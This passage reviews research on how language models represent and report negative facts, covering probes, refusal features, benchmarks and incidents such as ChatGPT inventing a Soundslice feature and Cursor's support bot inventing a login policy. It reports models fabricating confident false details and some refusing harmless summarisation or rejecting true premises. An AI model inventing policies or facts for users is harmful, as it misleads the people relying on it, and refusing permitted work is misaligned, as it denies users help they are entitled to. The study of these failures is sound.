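Marks and Tegmark (2023) found a more encouraging pattern in *The Geometry of Truth* with simpler statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was the opposite of the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles deeper in the network and lined up in later layers. Probes trained on both kinds of statement also worked better on other negated statements. Adding such a direction to the model's activations could make it label false statements as true, so the direction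 affects the model's output.

The probes weren't just detecting likely text. The probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with its truth when the statement was affirmative, but −0.63 when it was negated. For instance, the model ranked "France" as the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". As a result, probes trained to detect likely text did worse than chance on negated statements. The network could therefore distinguish true denials from false ones, even though it tended to assign higher probability to the false ones.

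*Truth is universal* (Bürger et al., 2024) proposed that a network needs two directions to represent truth. One separates true sentences from false ones, negated or not, and the other reverses when the sentence is negated. The paper's classifier, which uses both directions, distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) argue that this pair of directions is only a stage in the network's processing. They trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements got negated ones almost perfectly backwards. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked well on both. The reversing direction dominated at layer 7. The two directions were equally strong at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general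 direction dominated after that.

Layers can't explain everything, because Levinstein and Herrmann took their activations from the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, where the directions should already have lined up. They also used more varied statements than sentences about cities, more complicated probes and an older model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which tested Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, suggests that the model matters more than the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, that study found that truth directions carried over well to simple logical changes such as negation. So truth directions seem to carry over to negated statements in the later layers of newer models, at least for simple facts that the model has learned.

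### When answers ignore what a probe can find

A probe can succeed even when the model's own answers are wrong. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probe results with models' answers in six open models, before and after their later training. The models had to judge whether negated statements about which country a city is in were true or false, using 748 pairs of statements. In the table, a score of 0 means a model's answers didn't distinguish true statements from false ones, 4.54 is a perfect score, and a negative score means the answers tended to be reversed.

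| Model | Answers before later training | Answers after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Probes scored a perfect 4.54 on all six base models, including those that answered poorly. The base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 answered "False" to almost everything. The two Gemma base models rarely gave either permitted answer, so their scores are less reliable.

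Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth of the denials but failed to use it. The perfect probe scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because every statement in the set was negated. A probe could score perfectly by detecting whether the city and country belong together and reversing the result, even if "not" had no effect on the network.

A second probe avoids this problem because it was trained only on affirmative statements. When tested on negated statements, it ranked false ones above true ones in the base versions of both OLMo 2 (−1.28) and Apertus (−1.43), which suggests that the models' truth directions didn't reflect the word "not". After the models were fine-tuned on example conversations, the scores rose to +0.69 and +3.05. Fine-tuning may therefore have changed how the networks combined "not" with the facts, as well as how they turned the result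 into an answer.

Patching supports the same conclusion for OLMo 2. Laubrock copied only the statement's layer 12 activations from the trained model into the base model, and this produced 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the same swap never produced more than 23%, and most of the improvement came from the tokens after the statement, where the model prepares its answer.

The example conversations used to train OLMo 2 included 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, and those for Apertus included about 2,300. Training on these requests may have fixed the answers, although Laubrock did not test this by removing them. If so, a few thousand examples were enough to correct a serious weakness from pretraining, and a finished assistant can read denials correctly even if its pretraining text contained too few of them.

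### Familiar names and the default refusal

When a visitor asks what time a non-existent pool opens, the question contains no "not". To avoid inventing an answer, the network has to detect that it lacks the information. Researchers have found a mechanism that partly does this, but it responds to names.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how language models distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features became active on the names of films, cities, songs and sports players that the model could recall facts about, while others became active on names it couldn't recall facts about.

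Steering showed that these features affect the model's behavior. Strengthening the feature for unfamiliar names made the chat version of Gemma decline questions about famous people and places. Strengthening the feature for familiar names made it answer questions about unfamiliar ones with invented details. Later heads normally retrieve facts about a name by attending to it, and the feature for unfamiliar names reduced that attention. The researchers found the features using the base model, so pretraining had already produced the distinction. Later training seems to have taught the model to use it when deciding whether to decline.

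*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. If the question contains a familiar name, other features suppress that group and the model answers. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, it replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model named a sport for Batkin too.

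The mechanism can fail even when researchers don't manipulate the network. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. For a less famous researcher, it declined to name one. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to switch off the default refusal even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers, so it produced a plausible title instead.

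Missing facilities could cause the same kind of error. If a visitor asks when the pool opens in a well-known town that has no pool, the familiar name may lead the network to suppress the refusal and give a typical opening time. The network would be more likely to refuse if asked about an obscure village, even though the lack of any mention of a pool is better evidence that none exists when the town is well known. This is a prediction, since neither study tested such questions.

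The evidence for the default refusal also comes from a few short questions put to a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. Anthropic's researchers reported that their tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ferrando and colleagues studied small models, but the two studies reached similar conclusions using different models.

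## Tests of what models know about negative facts

The question "Does the town have a swimming pool?" contains no negation, but a correct answer may require a negative fact. Researchers test whether models have learned such facts by asking about false claims and nonexistent things and checking whether the models deny them. The results depend heavily on the required form of the answer.

### Asking and writing

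In the most direct early test, Chen and colleagues compared models' answers to yes-or-no questions with sentences the models wrote from keywords. They used 4,000 triples from ConceptNet, half positive facts and half negative. The keywords never included a negation, so for "lion, located at, ocean" the model had to add the "don't" itself. The table gives the share of correct answers when the prompt included two worked examples, one positive and one negative.

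| Model | Negative facts, asked | Negative facts, writing | Positive facts, asked | Positive facts, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 11B | 81.0% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 97.5% |
| Codex | 81.7% | 38.0% | 89.2% | 96.6% |
| InstructGPT-002 | 86.1% | 48.7% | 81.7% | 92.9% |
| InstructGPT-003 | 81.3% | 58.1% | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| ChatGPT | 82.0% | 69.8% | 82.9% | 89.8% |

When answering questions, the models did about as well on negative facts as on positive ones. When writing sentences, they got most positive facts right but many negative facts wrong. The original GPT-3 was an exception. Given ten examples, it put negations in most of its sentences and got 79.8% of negative facts right but only 30.9% of positive ones. The paper reports InstructGPT-002's score as 48.7% in one place and 51.4% in another, and the second figure fits the model's reported overall accuracy better.

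A sentence about a negative fact counted as correct if it contained a negation, a rule that agreed with human judgment in 95 of 100 cases. Some of the sentences marked as wrong were false, such as "Worms can eat birds", but the rule also marked "Some people desire to eat alone" as wrong, though it is true. More than half of the negative facts in the dataset are about what someone or something doesn't want, while fewer than 4% of the positive facts are about wants. This makes it harder to compare results on positive and negative facts, but it doesn't affect the comparison between asking models questions and having them write sentences, because both tasks used the same facts.

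### Is reporting bias the cause?

InstructGPT-002 seemed to interpret keywords almost as well as questions, since its accuracy fell by only about four points when it had to answer yes or no from keywords instead. When it had to write a sentence in response to the question, it did almost as well as when answering yes or no. So the model had learned most of these facts, but whether it used them in a sentence depended on the prompt.

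Chen and colleagues suggest that the question helps because text often contains a question followed by a reply such as "No, lions do not live in the ocean". About 85% of InstructGPT-002's sentences began with "yes" or "no" when the prompt had no examples, but fewer than 4% did when it had ten, as in the comparison above. The model therefore didn't need to write "no" first to get the rest of the sentence right.

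They also sorted the facts by how often their words appear together in Wikipedia and in a collection of everyday statements. For the three best models, accuracy on negative facts dropped in the group whose words appear together most often, while accuracy on positive facts was highest there. For example, "worm" and "bird" often appear together because birds eat worms, and the model wrote that worms eat birds. This looks like the shortcut from "amphibian" to "frog" that Zhou and colleagues found inside networks. The shortcut is a different problem from a shortage of denials, although more denials might weaken it.

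When the prompt included five positive examples, raising the number of negative examples from five to fifteen improved the sentences about negative facts without making the others worse. Chen and colleagues take this as support for reporting bias as the cause of the errors. But examples also show a model what kind of sentence the user wants, so they could help whatever the cause. Even a person asked to write a sentence from "lion" and "ocean" might assume that the two belong together.

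Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy on negative facts but reduced it on positive ones. In one version, the examples in the prompt used deduction: intelligent beings can think, computers cannot think, so computers are not intelligent beings. With two examples, this raised Codex's accuracy on negative facts from 38.0% to 56.6% but lowered its accuracy on positive facts from 96.6% to 86.9%. InstructGPT-002 gained about six points on negative facts and lost about six on positive ones, so its overall accuracy stayed at 72.1%. Exceptions may be part of the reason, since reasoning about whether birds can fly may bring up penguins. Adding words such as "usually" to the ten-example prompts, without any reasoning, raised InstructGPT-002's accuracy from 61.4% to 70.1% on negative facts and slightly on positive ones too.

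Reporting bias plausibly explains how these models write, but the study didn't count denials in their training text or change that text. The results are also evidence against the stronger claim that the scarcity of denials kept the models from learning that lions don't live in the ocean, because the models would then have answered the questions badly too. Everyday facts are easier than village pools, though, because a model can work out where lions live from what it has learned about land animals.

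The gap between how well models answer questions about negative facts and how well they write sentences about them was already shrinking in 2023. It was 37 points for InstructGPT-002 and 12 for ChatGPT, or 7 with ten examples. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback helped, because it often includes corrections and rebuttals. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on current models, so the gap may have closed since then.

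### Producing negative facts on request

The same version of InstructGPT also had some trouble naming things that are not the case. *Negated Complementary Commonsense using Large Language Models* (Rezaei and Reformat, 2023) tested it with questions such as what a person does not feel after someone accepts their invitation. Human judges accepted 78.7% of the model's answers to these negated questions and 88.7% of its answers to the ordinary versions. They accepted 89.8% of its answers to the negated questions when the examples in the prompt first answered the ordinary question ("happy and appreciated") and then ruled that answer out. Rezaei and Reformat had picked relations on which the model did badly in an initial test, so the gap is probably smaller for other questions.

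Picking out the few absences worth mentioning is a harder task. In *Can large language models generate salient negative statements?*, Arnaout and Razniewski (2023) compared lists of noteworthy negative statements about 50 subjects, half of them named things such as people and places, and half everyday concepts such as jogging. The lists came from two language models, crowd workers, peer-based inference, and a method that collects search queries such as "why doesn't Amazon accept PayPal". The table shows how an expert judged the top five statements from each source. A statement has a positive meaning if it contains a negation but denies nothing of substance, as in "Lebanon isn't devoid of historical sites".

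| Source | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Positive meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-based inference | 75% | 13% | 12% | 0% |
| Crowd workers | 69% | 5% | 12% | 14% |
| ChatGPT, with definition and examples | 66% | 17% | 10% | 7% |
| ChatGPT, instruction only | 60% | 10% | 19% | 11% |
| Alpaca, with definition and examples | 47% | 38% | 4% | 10% |
| Search queries | 33% | 26% | 41% | 0% |

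ChatGPT came close to the crowd workers, who produced even more statements with a positive meaning, but it made two to three times as many false denials. One of its statements, that Brendan Fraser had never won an Oscar, became false in 2023, after the model's training data ended. A single event can make this kind of negative fact false, and a model will keep repeating it until someone retrains the model or supplies newer text.

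ChatGPT's first choices were often good. When the prompt included a definition and examples, the correct ones scored 0.89 out of 1 for interest, about the same as those from peer-based inference (0.88), a method that Arnaout and Razniewski had helped to develop. But ChatGPT's later statements about everyday concepts were less often correct. When the prompt contained only the instruction, 72% of its first statements about these concepts were correct, compared with 50% of its top five.

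Changing a single word in the instruction also changed the results. When asked for "negated" statements, ChatGPT produced ones like "Stephen Hawking was not a physicist", apparently because it interpreted the request as an instruction to add "not" to true sentences. When asked for "negative" statements, it apologised that it couldn't say bad things about people.

### Questions whose correct answer is an empty set

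The LM-KBC challenges, a series of competitions in building knowledge bases from language models, include questions whose correct answer is empty, like the one about who manages a non-existent pool. In the first challenge, according to *Prompting as Probing* (2022), five of the twelve relations allowed empty answers. One was place of death, which is empty for the many people in the dataset who are still alive.

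*REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) describes a system for the 2026 successor to these challenges. It uses Mistral-Small-24B, an open model from 2025, without search or further training. The prompt makes the model check whether an answer can exist before naming one. For instance, to find the stock exchange where a company's shares trade, the model must identify the company and consider whether it is private, a nonprofit or an unlisted subsidiary. If it is any of these, the model returns an empty list.

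Removing this check lowered the model's F1 score, which rewards a system for giving all the correct answers and no wrong ones. The score fell from 0.76 to 0.57 for stock exchanges and from 0.50 to 0.36 for cities of death, because the model invented answers where there were none. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model must have learned something about which companies are private and which people are alive, but it often didn't use that information without the check. This resembles the gap between asking and writing, since the model can use a fact when asked whether an answer exists but fail to use it when asked for a name.

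The challenge doesn't fully distinguish having no answer from not knowing the answer. Its answer key uses an empty list both for people who are alive and for people whose city of death is unknown, and the check returns an empty list when the model lacks information. Some of the improvement may come from the system abstaining. An F1 score also doesn't show how many real answers the check suppressed. The full system did best on land borders (0.95 on the final test), where the correct answer for island countries is an empty list and nearly every country is well documented.

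### "None of the above"

Multiple-choice tests can also show whether a model can reject every answer listed. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic subjects, with "None of the above". The scores of 28 models fell by roughly 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3 went from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. When "None of the above" replaced a wrong option instead, the models ranked almost exactly as they did on the original test.

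The drop was much smaller in mathematics than in business ethics. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question and then see that it isn't listed, but in business ethics it has to judge each option, and one will usually look better than the rest. Students also do worse on such questions, with their average score falling from 61% to 42% in an earlier study that Tam and colleagues cite. A model that picks the least bad option may be doing what exams reward, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that it doesn't know the fact.

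Models trained to reason at length before answering seem to lose less accuracy. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the same change to 68 medical questions, and a clinician confirmed that no remaining option was correct. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and from 81% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model. Every model in the study dates from early 2025 or before.

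Training on such questions helps too, but part of the gain can come from the model choosing "None of the above" more often. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones on a mix of the original and altered questions. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when that option was wrong.

The most recent results come from decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, on lists where "none of the above" was the only correct choice. The models chose it 93% to 100% of the time when the other options came from unrelated questions, and 79% to 88% of the time when they were passages on related subjects that didn't support the answer. In human rights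 cases where the court had found no violation, the other options were legal articles the government might have violated, and the models chose "none" only 7% to 37% of the time.

The models can therefore reject options that are obviously irrelevant but have more trouble with plausible ones. The court cases are an unusually hard test, because 847 of the 1,000 cases in the full dataset involved a violation. A model that had learned how such cases usually end would guess a violation. Video models may be worse at rejecting wrong options. According to *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), six of them gave "none of the above" a probability near zero even when it was correct, and removing the correct answer hardly reduced their confidence in the option they chose.

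### Saying "no" too often

In all of these errors, the models supply something where there is nothing, as reporting bias predicts. Yes-or-no questions often produce the opposite error. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and three small open models on seven sets of questions. They asked each question in two formats. One required "yes" or "no", and the other offered two written options with the same meanings, such as "The town has a pool" and "The town does not have a pool".

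For each format, they calculated

Δ = accuracy when the answer is "no" − accuracy when the answer is "yes".

Their negative bias score is half the difference between the formats:

score = ½ × (Δ for yes-or-no questions − Δ for written options).

Suppose a model answers questions about 50 towns without a pool and 50 towns with one. When it replies "yes" or "no", it answers correctly for 45 of the towns without a pool and 30 of the towns with one, so Δ is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. When it chooses between written options, it answers correctly for 40 and 35, so Δ is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. The score is half the difference between the two Δ values, or (0.3 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.1. A positive score means that the yes-or-no format pushes the model towards denial.

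Song and colleagues also sorted the questions by whether each model had the relevant knowledge. For questions from existing yes-or-no datasets, they asked the model to choose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know", and kept only questions where it made the same choice with the options in three different orders. On StrategyQA, a set of multi-step questions, GPT-4o's negative bias score was 0.04 where it had the correct knowledge and 0.30 where it had none. Across all models and datasets, the score was positive in 24 of the 28 cases where the knowledge was missing.

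For three of the four models, just labelling the answers "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" usually weakened the lean towards "no" and improved accuracy. "No" might be a sensible guess when a model can't recall any support for a claim, since missing support can be evidence that the claim is false, but that wouldn't explain why the format matters so much.

The score only compares two formats, so a positive score doesn't always mean that a model says "no" too often. GPT-4o scored 0.15 on medical questions where it lacked the knowledge, yet it was more accurate on "yes" questions in both formats. Mistral 7B leaned strongly towards "yes" on the same dataset.

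Supplying relevant text reduced the bias. Allowing the models to say that a question was unanswerable also reduced it in most cases, but it led Qwen2.5 7B to withdraw about 60% of its correct "no" answers to questions it had the knowledge to answer. GPT-4o withdrew only 7%. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Large Language Models are Skeptics* (2024), found that even with text supplied, models were more likely to reject true statements if they had answered incorrectly without it.

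Step-by-step reasoning usually made the bias worse. When asked whether the author of the novel *Elizabeth and After* had attended the University of Toronto, GPT-4o at first correctly answered "yes". When it reasoned first, it identified the author as Matt Cohen, noted that no widely available information showed he had studied there, and changed its answer to "no". In effect, it applied the closed-world assumption to its own memory. Chen and colleagues also found that reasoning made models write more denials, both true and false. Reasoning may therefore improve accuracy when a model affirms too much and reduce it when a model denies too much.

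### Agreement and disagreement

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes, a tendency called acquiescence bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for it with questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral question offered two labels, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

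In English, all five models rejected the first label more often when the question required a yes or no answer. GPT-4o chose the second label 1,265 times for the neutral questions and answered "no" 2,145 times to the direct ones. Most of the models also seemed to say "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then means agreement. Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no" whatever it means. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

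The English counts seem to support a different reading, that the models tend to disagree with whatever the question proposes. Braun compares "no" answers to the "disagree" questions with choices of the second label, but "no" in those questions corresponds to the first label. GPT-4o chose the first label 2,129 times, so consistent answers would have included as many "no" answers to the "disagree" questions, but it gave only 1,476. The other four models also fell short. The shortfall could also come from the neutral questions, if the models favoured the label that came first.

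### Denying when asked and affirming when writing

The same model can be more accurate on negative facts than on positive ones in one task and less accurate in another. Chen and colleagues found that InstructGPT-002 was 4 points more accurate on negative facts when answering questions, but 44 points less accurate on them when writing sentences about the same facts. ChatGPT was almost equally accurate on both kinds of fact when answering questions, but 20 points less accurate on negative ones when writing.

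A likely reason is that denial is easier when answering a yes-or-no question than when writing about a subject. "No" is one of the question's two expected answers, so a model that recalls nothing in favour of the claim has some reason to choose it. When a model writes about "the village swimming pool", it tends to continue as people do when they write about pools that exist, and nothing in the task prompts it to check whether the village has one. A model that lacks evidence either way can therefore deny that a real pool exists when asked, but invent opening hours for a nonexistent one when writing about the village.

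This explanation combines results from different models and different questions. To test it, researchers could pick villages that a model knows little about, ask it whether each one has a pool, and separately ask it for a paragraph about each village's leisure facilities. If reporting bias made the model overestimate how many villages have pools, it should both answer "yes" too often and write about pools that don't exist. On yes-or-no questions where models lacked the knowledge, Song and colleagues mostly found the opposite, so a shortage of denials in text is a better explanation of what models write than of how they answer direct questions.

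## Invented services, features and events: incidents and tests

When a language model refers people to a service that doesn't exist, they have usually asked for help, a recommendation or an explanation, rather than whether the service exists. If models are more likely to deny that something exists when answering yes-or-no questions than when writing about a subject, these requests are the most likely to produce false claims that something exists.

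### A music feature and a hot spring

Soundslice is a music website that can scan a photograph of sheet music and play it back. In 2025, its error logs began to fill up with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing guitar tablature typed in plain text, which the scanner couldn't read. Holovaty (2025), in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, describes trying ChatGPT to find out why. It was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature to hear it. The site had never had this feature, but new users kept arriving expecting it, so the company built it.

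Holovaty doesn't quote the users' prompts, but they had probably asked for a guitar part or for help playing one. A question such as "How can I hear this?" assumes only that there is some way to hear it, which is true. ChatGPT added the website and the feature. The invented feature was similar to a real one, because Soundslice did play back music from photographs.

In July 2025, a tour company posted an article called "7 Best Hot Springs Tasmania Experiences for 2026", which recommended Weldborough Hot Springs as a peaceful escape. Weldborough, a small town in north-east Tasmania, has never had hot springs, according to Saueurs in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring*. The owner of the local hotel was soon getting about five phone calls a day about them, and two or three people a day were turning up to look, Ralphs reports in *AI on Australian travel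 company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*. The tour company said that a marketing contractor had used AI, and that the article went online without the usual check while the company's owner was abroad.

Neither report gives the contractor's prompt, but the article's title suggests a request for a list of seven. The article included a real thermal spring at Hastings, but also Liaweenee, which is known as the coldest place in Australia. Its inclusion suggests there were too few real springs to fill the list, so asking for seven may have caused much of the problem.

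Saueurs also describes two tourists in Peru who paid about €140 to reach a remote road on their way to a "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" that doesn't exist. In Japan, ChatGPT gave two hikers the wrong hours for a mountain ropeway, and they were stranded at the top after dark. The ropeway was real, so a model can also invent details, such as opening hours, about things that exist.

### A login rule and a law school

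In April 2025, users of the coding assistant Cursor were being logged out when they switched devices. When they asked customer support why, an AI system signing itself "Sam" replied by email that this was expected under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email as saying that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription". The policy did not exist, according to *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025). The company said it was investigating a bug.

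The question "Why was I logged out?" presupposes a reason, and here the reason was a bug. Help pages don't cover bugs that nobody has diagnosed yet, but companies often write about login rules, so a rule was a plausible guess. The invented limit of one device also falsely implied that customers couldn't use two. Researchers can count such an error as an invention or a denial, depending on how they describe it.

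Alaska's court system found a similar error while testing a chatbot meant to help people deal with the property of relatives who had died. When testers asked "Where do I get legal help?", the chatbot suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska. Alaska has no law school, as NBC News reports in *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026). The developers had meant the chatbot to use only its own collection of documents, but they had trouble with such inventions in every model they tried. They found this one before the chatbot's public release, which was in January 2026 according to NACM's *Court Leader's Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026).

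Most American states have a law school, so a model that generalises from other states will predict one in Alaska. The question didn't mention a law school, so presupposition can't be the main cause.

### What incidents leave out

These cases don't show how often models invent things, because nobody knows how many people asked ChatGPT about guitar tablature and got correct advice, or how many AI-written travel articles recommend only real places. Records of incidents also depend on press coverage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1409* (2026) covers Weldborough and lists a single news report, published about six months after the travel article went online.

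False denials are even less likely to reach such a record. A visitor who is wrongly told that a town has no pool stays away, and nobody at the pool notices. Soundslice learned of an invented feature from its logs because people tried to use it, but the logs couldn't have shown ChatGPT denying that a real feature existed. Researchers noticed ChatGPT's false denial of Brendan Fraser's Oscar only because they were checking a list of negative statements.

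Audits of government information measure error rates, but mostly for errors other than invention. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with a search tool on 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in the United States, Canada and Australia. The models averaged 65.6% accuracy on questions about national government and 56.7% on questions about local government. Five people with a search engine averaged about 93% on a sample of the questions. The researchers suspect that models do worse on local questions because local sources are scarce in training text, but they didn't test this.

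*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on questions about British government services. Without worked examples in the prompt, no model abstained on more than 1.4% of the questions. Abstaining included rejecting a mistaken assumption in the question, so the models hardly ever did that either. But the questions came from government web pages that answer them, so there was little reason to abstain.

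Neither audit can measure how often a model invents a service, because every question is about something that a government page describes. To measure that, an audit would also need questions about services that the government doesn't offer, such as a grant that exists in Scotland but not in Wales.

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the British government's chatbot, which answers only from published guidance, improved from 76% to 90% accuracy during testing. Its inaccurate answers often covered only part of the question. Such an omission and an invented benefit would count as the same kind of failure in a single accuracy score.

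### Made-up names

Researchers can measure invention directly by asking models about things that don't exist. Older sets of questions with false premises are no longer much use because recent models handle them easily, according to *MultiHoax* (2025). *HalluLens* (2025) had language models invent names of businesses, events and products, then used web searches to remove any that already existed. A drawback is that models often recognise that names they invented themselves aren't real.

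Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, created 62,411 names by recombining parts of real ones. About three fifths are technical terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis", and the rest are mostly events, such as "Delta Air train crash". They discarded any name that appeared even once in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A name missing from the collection could still be real, and a later web search suggested that 4.6% of the names they checked did exist. Removing those names didn't change the findings.

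The researchers asked a model several questions about each name, and another model judged whether each answer treated the name as real. The table shows the rate of false affirmations, which is the share of answers about 1,200 made-up events, works and places that treated them as real.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
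| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0% | 23.9% | 16.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.0% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 3.9% | 57.7% | 38.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |

When asked whether an invented thing existed, every model except Gemma 3 12B said yes less than a tenth of the time. When the question assumed it existed, most of them answered wrongly several times as often. GPT-OSS 20B on low reasoning accepted fewer than one in twenty of the made-up names as real, but gave a location for four in five of them.

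Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, since it made fewer errors on dates and places than on existence. It was also among the models that abstained most on common, real names, so its abstentions were partly indiscriminate. The scoring may also have lowered its error rate on dates and places, because an answer such as "there is no date associated with this event" counts as an abstention even though it treats the event as real.

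An abstention can also contain invented details. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false or invented information in 17% of them. Qwen3 8B correctly replied that the "Delta Air train crash" wasn't a well-documented event, but then described a derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

Models treated made-up names much like rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, the abstention rate for made-up names correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare real names and only 0.31 with the rate for common ones. This suggests that training a model to abstain on unfamiliar names would make it abstain on real villages as well as imaginary ones. However, the rates are averages, so they don't prove that a model can't tell an invented festival from an obscure one.

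### "Is there a pool?" and "When does the pool open?"

The *PhantomBench* results are the closest available match to asking about a pool in these two ways, but the two pool questions differ in the kind of answer they need (a yes or no versus a time) as well as in what they presuppose. Rates of false affirmation also vary a good deal among the questions that presuppose existence. Gemini 3.6 Flash falsely affirmed made-up events about twice as often when asked what the event was as when asked when it happened. Jung and Gonen suggest that open-ended questions allow more plausible answers. A model can describe a festival in general terms without giving a year.

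A better-controlled comparison would keep the claim the same and vary only how strongly the wording assumes it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* comes close to this with about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, some true and some false. Each claim appears in requests of five strengths. Applied to the pool, they might be:

1. "Does the town have a pool?"
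2. "I think the town has a pool. Is that right?"
3. "What do visitors' reviews say about the town's pool?"
4. "Write an article about the town's pool."
5. "Write an article proving that the town has a pool, and cite your sources."

As the wording became stronger, models agreed with claims more often, whether the claims were true or false. At the strongest level, even models using reasoning failed to challenge 37% to 70% of the false claims. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points and made the models less likely to give a neutral answer.

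The two strongest levels require a piece of writing, so they change both the task and the presupposition, and the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from each. It does rule out the simple explanation that the models lacked the relevant facts, because the same model often rejected a claim when asked a neutral question but supported it when asked to write an article.

The researchers also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model's written reasoning showed uncertainty, but the answer still supported the claim. About 12% contained fabricated evidence, nearly all of it in response to requests for articles. The Weldborough case fits this pattern, since the task was to write about hot springs and the output described a secluded forest retreat.

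### Rejecting things that are real

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the language model that Apple offers to app developers on its devices. They asked it 110 questions with false premises, many about things that don't exist, and 150 ordinary questions with real answers. Without the ordinary questions, a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Apple's model confidently answered 69.1% of the false-premise questions and wrongly declined only 0.7% of the ordinary ones.

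Three open models of similar size answered far fewer of the false-premise questions than Apple's model did: 26.4% for Gemma 3 4B, 12.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.3% for Ministral 3B. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Apple's model had to fit its answers into a fixed structure and the others ran on a different system. A structure with a space for an answer may make a model less likely to point out the false premise. Apple's model also refused to summarise 18.4% of a set of harmless texts, while the other models refused none, so it didn't have a general bias against refusing.

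Making a model check premises can also cause it to fail to accept true ones. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* tested methods that first identify what a question assumes and then decide whether it is true. The researchers gave models 300 true and 300 false premises generated from Wikidata, with no supporting documents. The table shows how often the models rejected a false premise and how often they failed to accept a true one.

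| Model | False premises rejected | True premises not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 77.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 96.3% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 98.0% | 91.0% |

The small models rejected nearly everything, so their high scores on false premises are little evidence that they can tell true from false. Gemini 3 Flash did distinguish the two here, but it failed to accept 67% of the true premises about cancer. More reasoning didn't help, and it raised that figure to 78%. The researchers conclude that models often reject what they can't prove.

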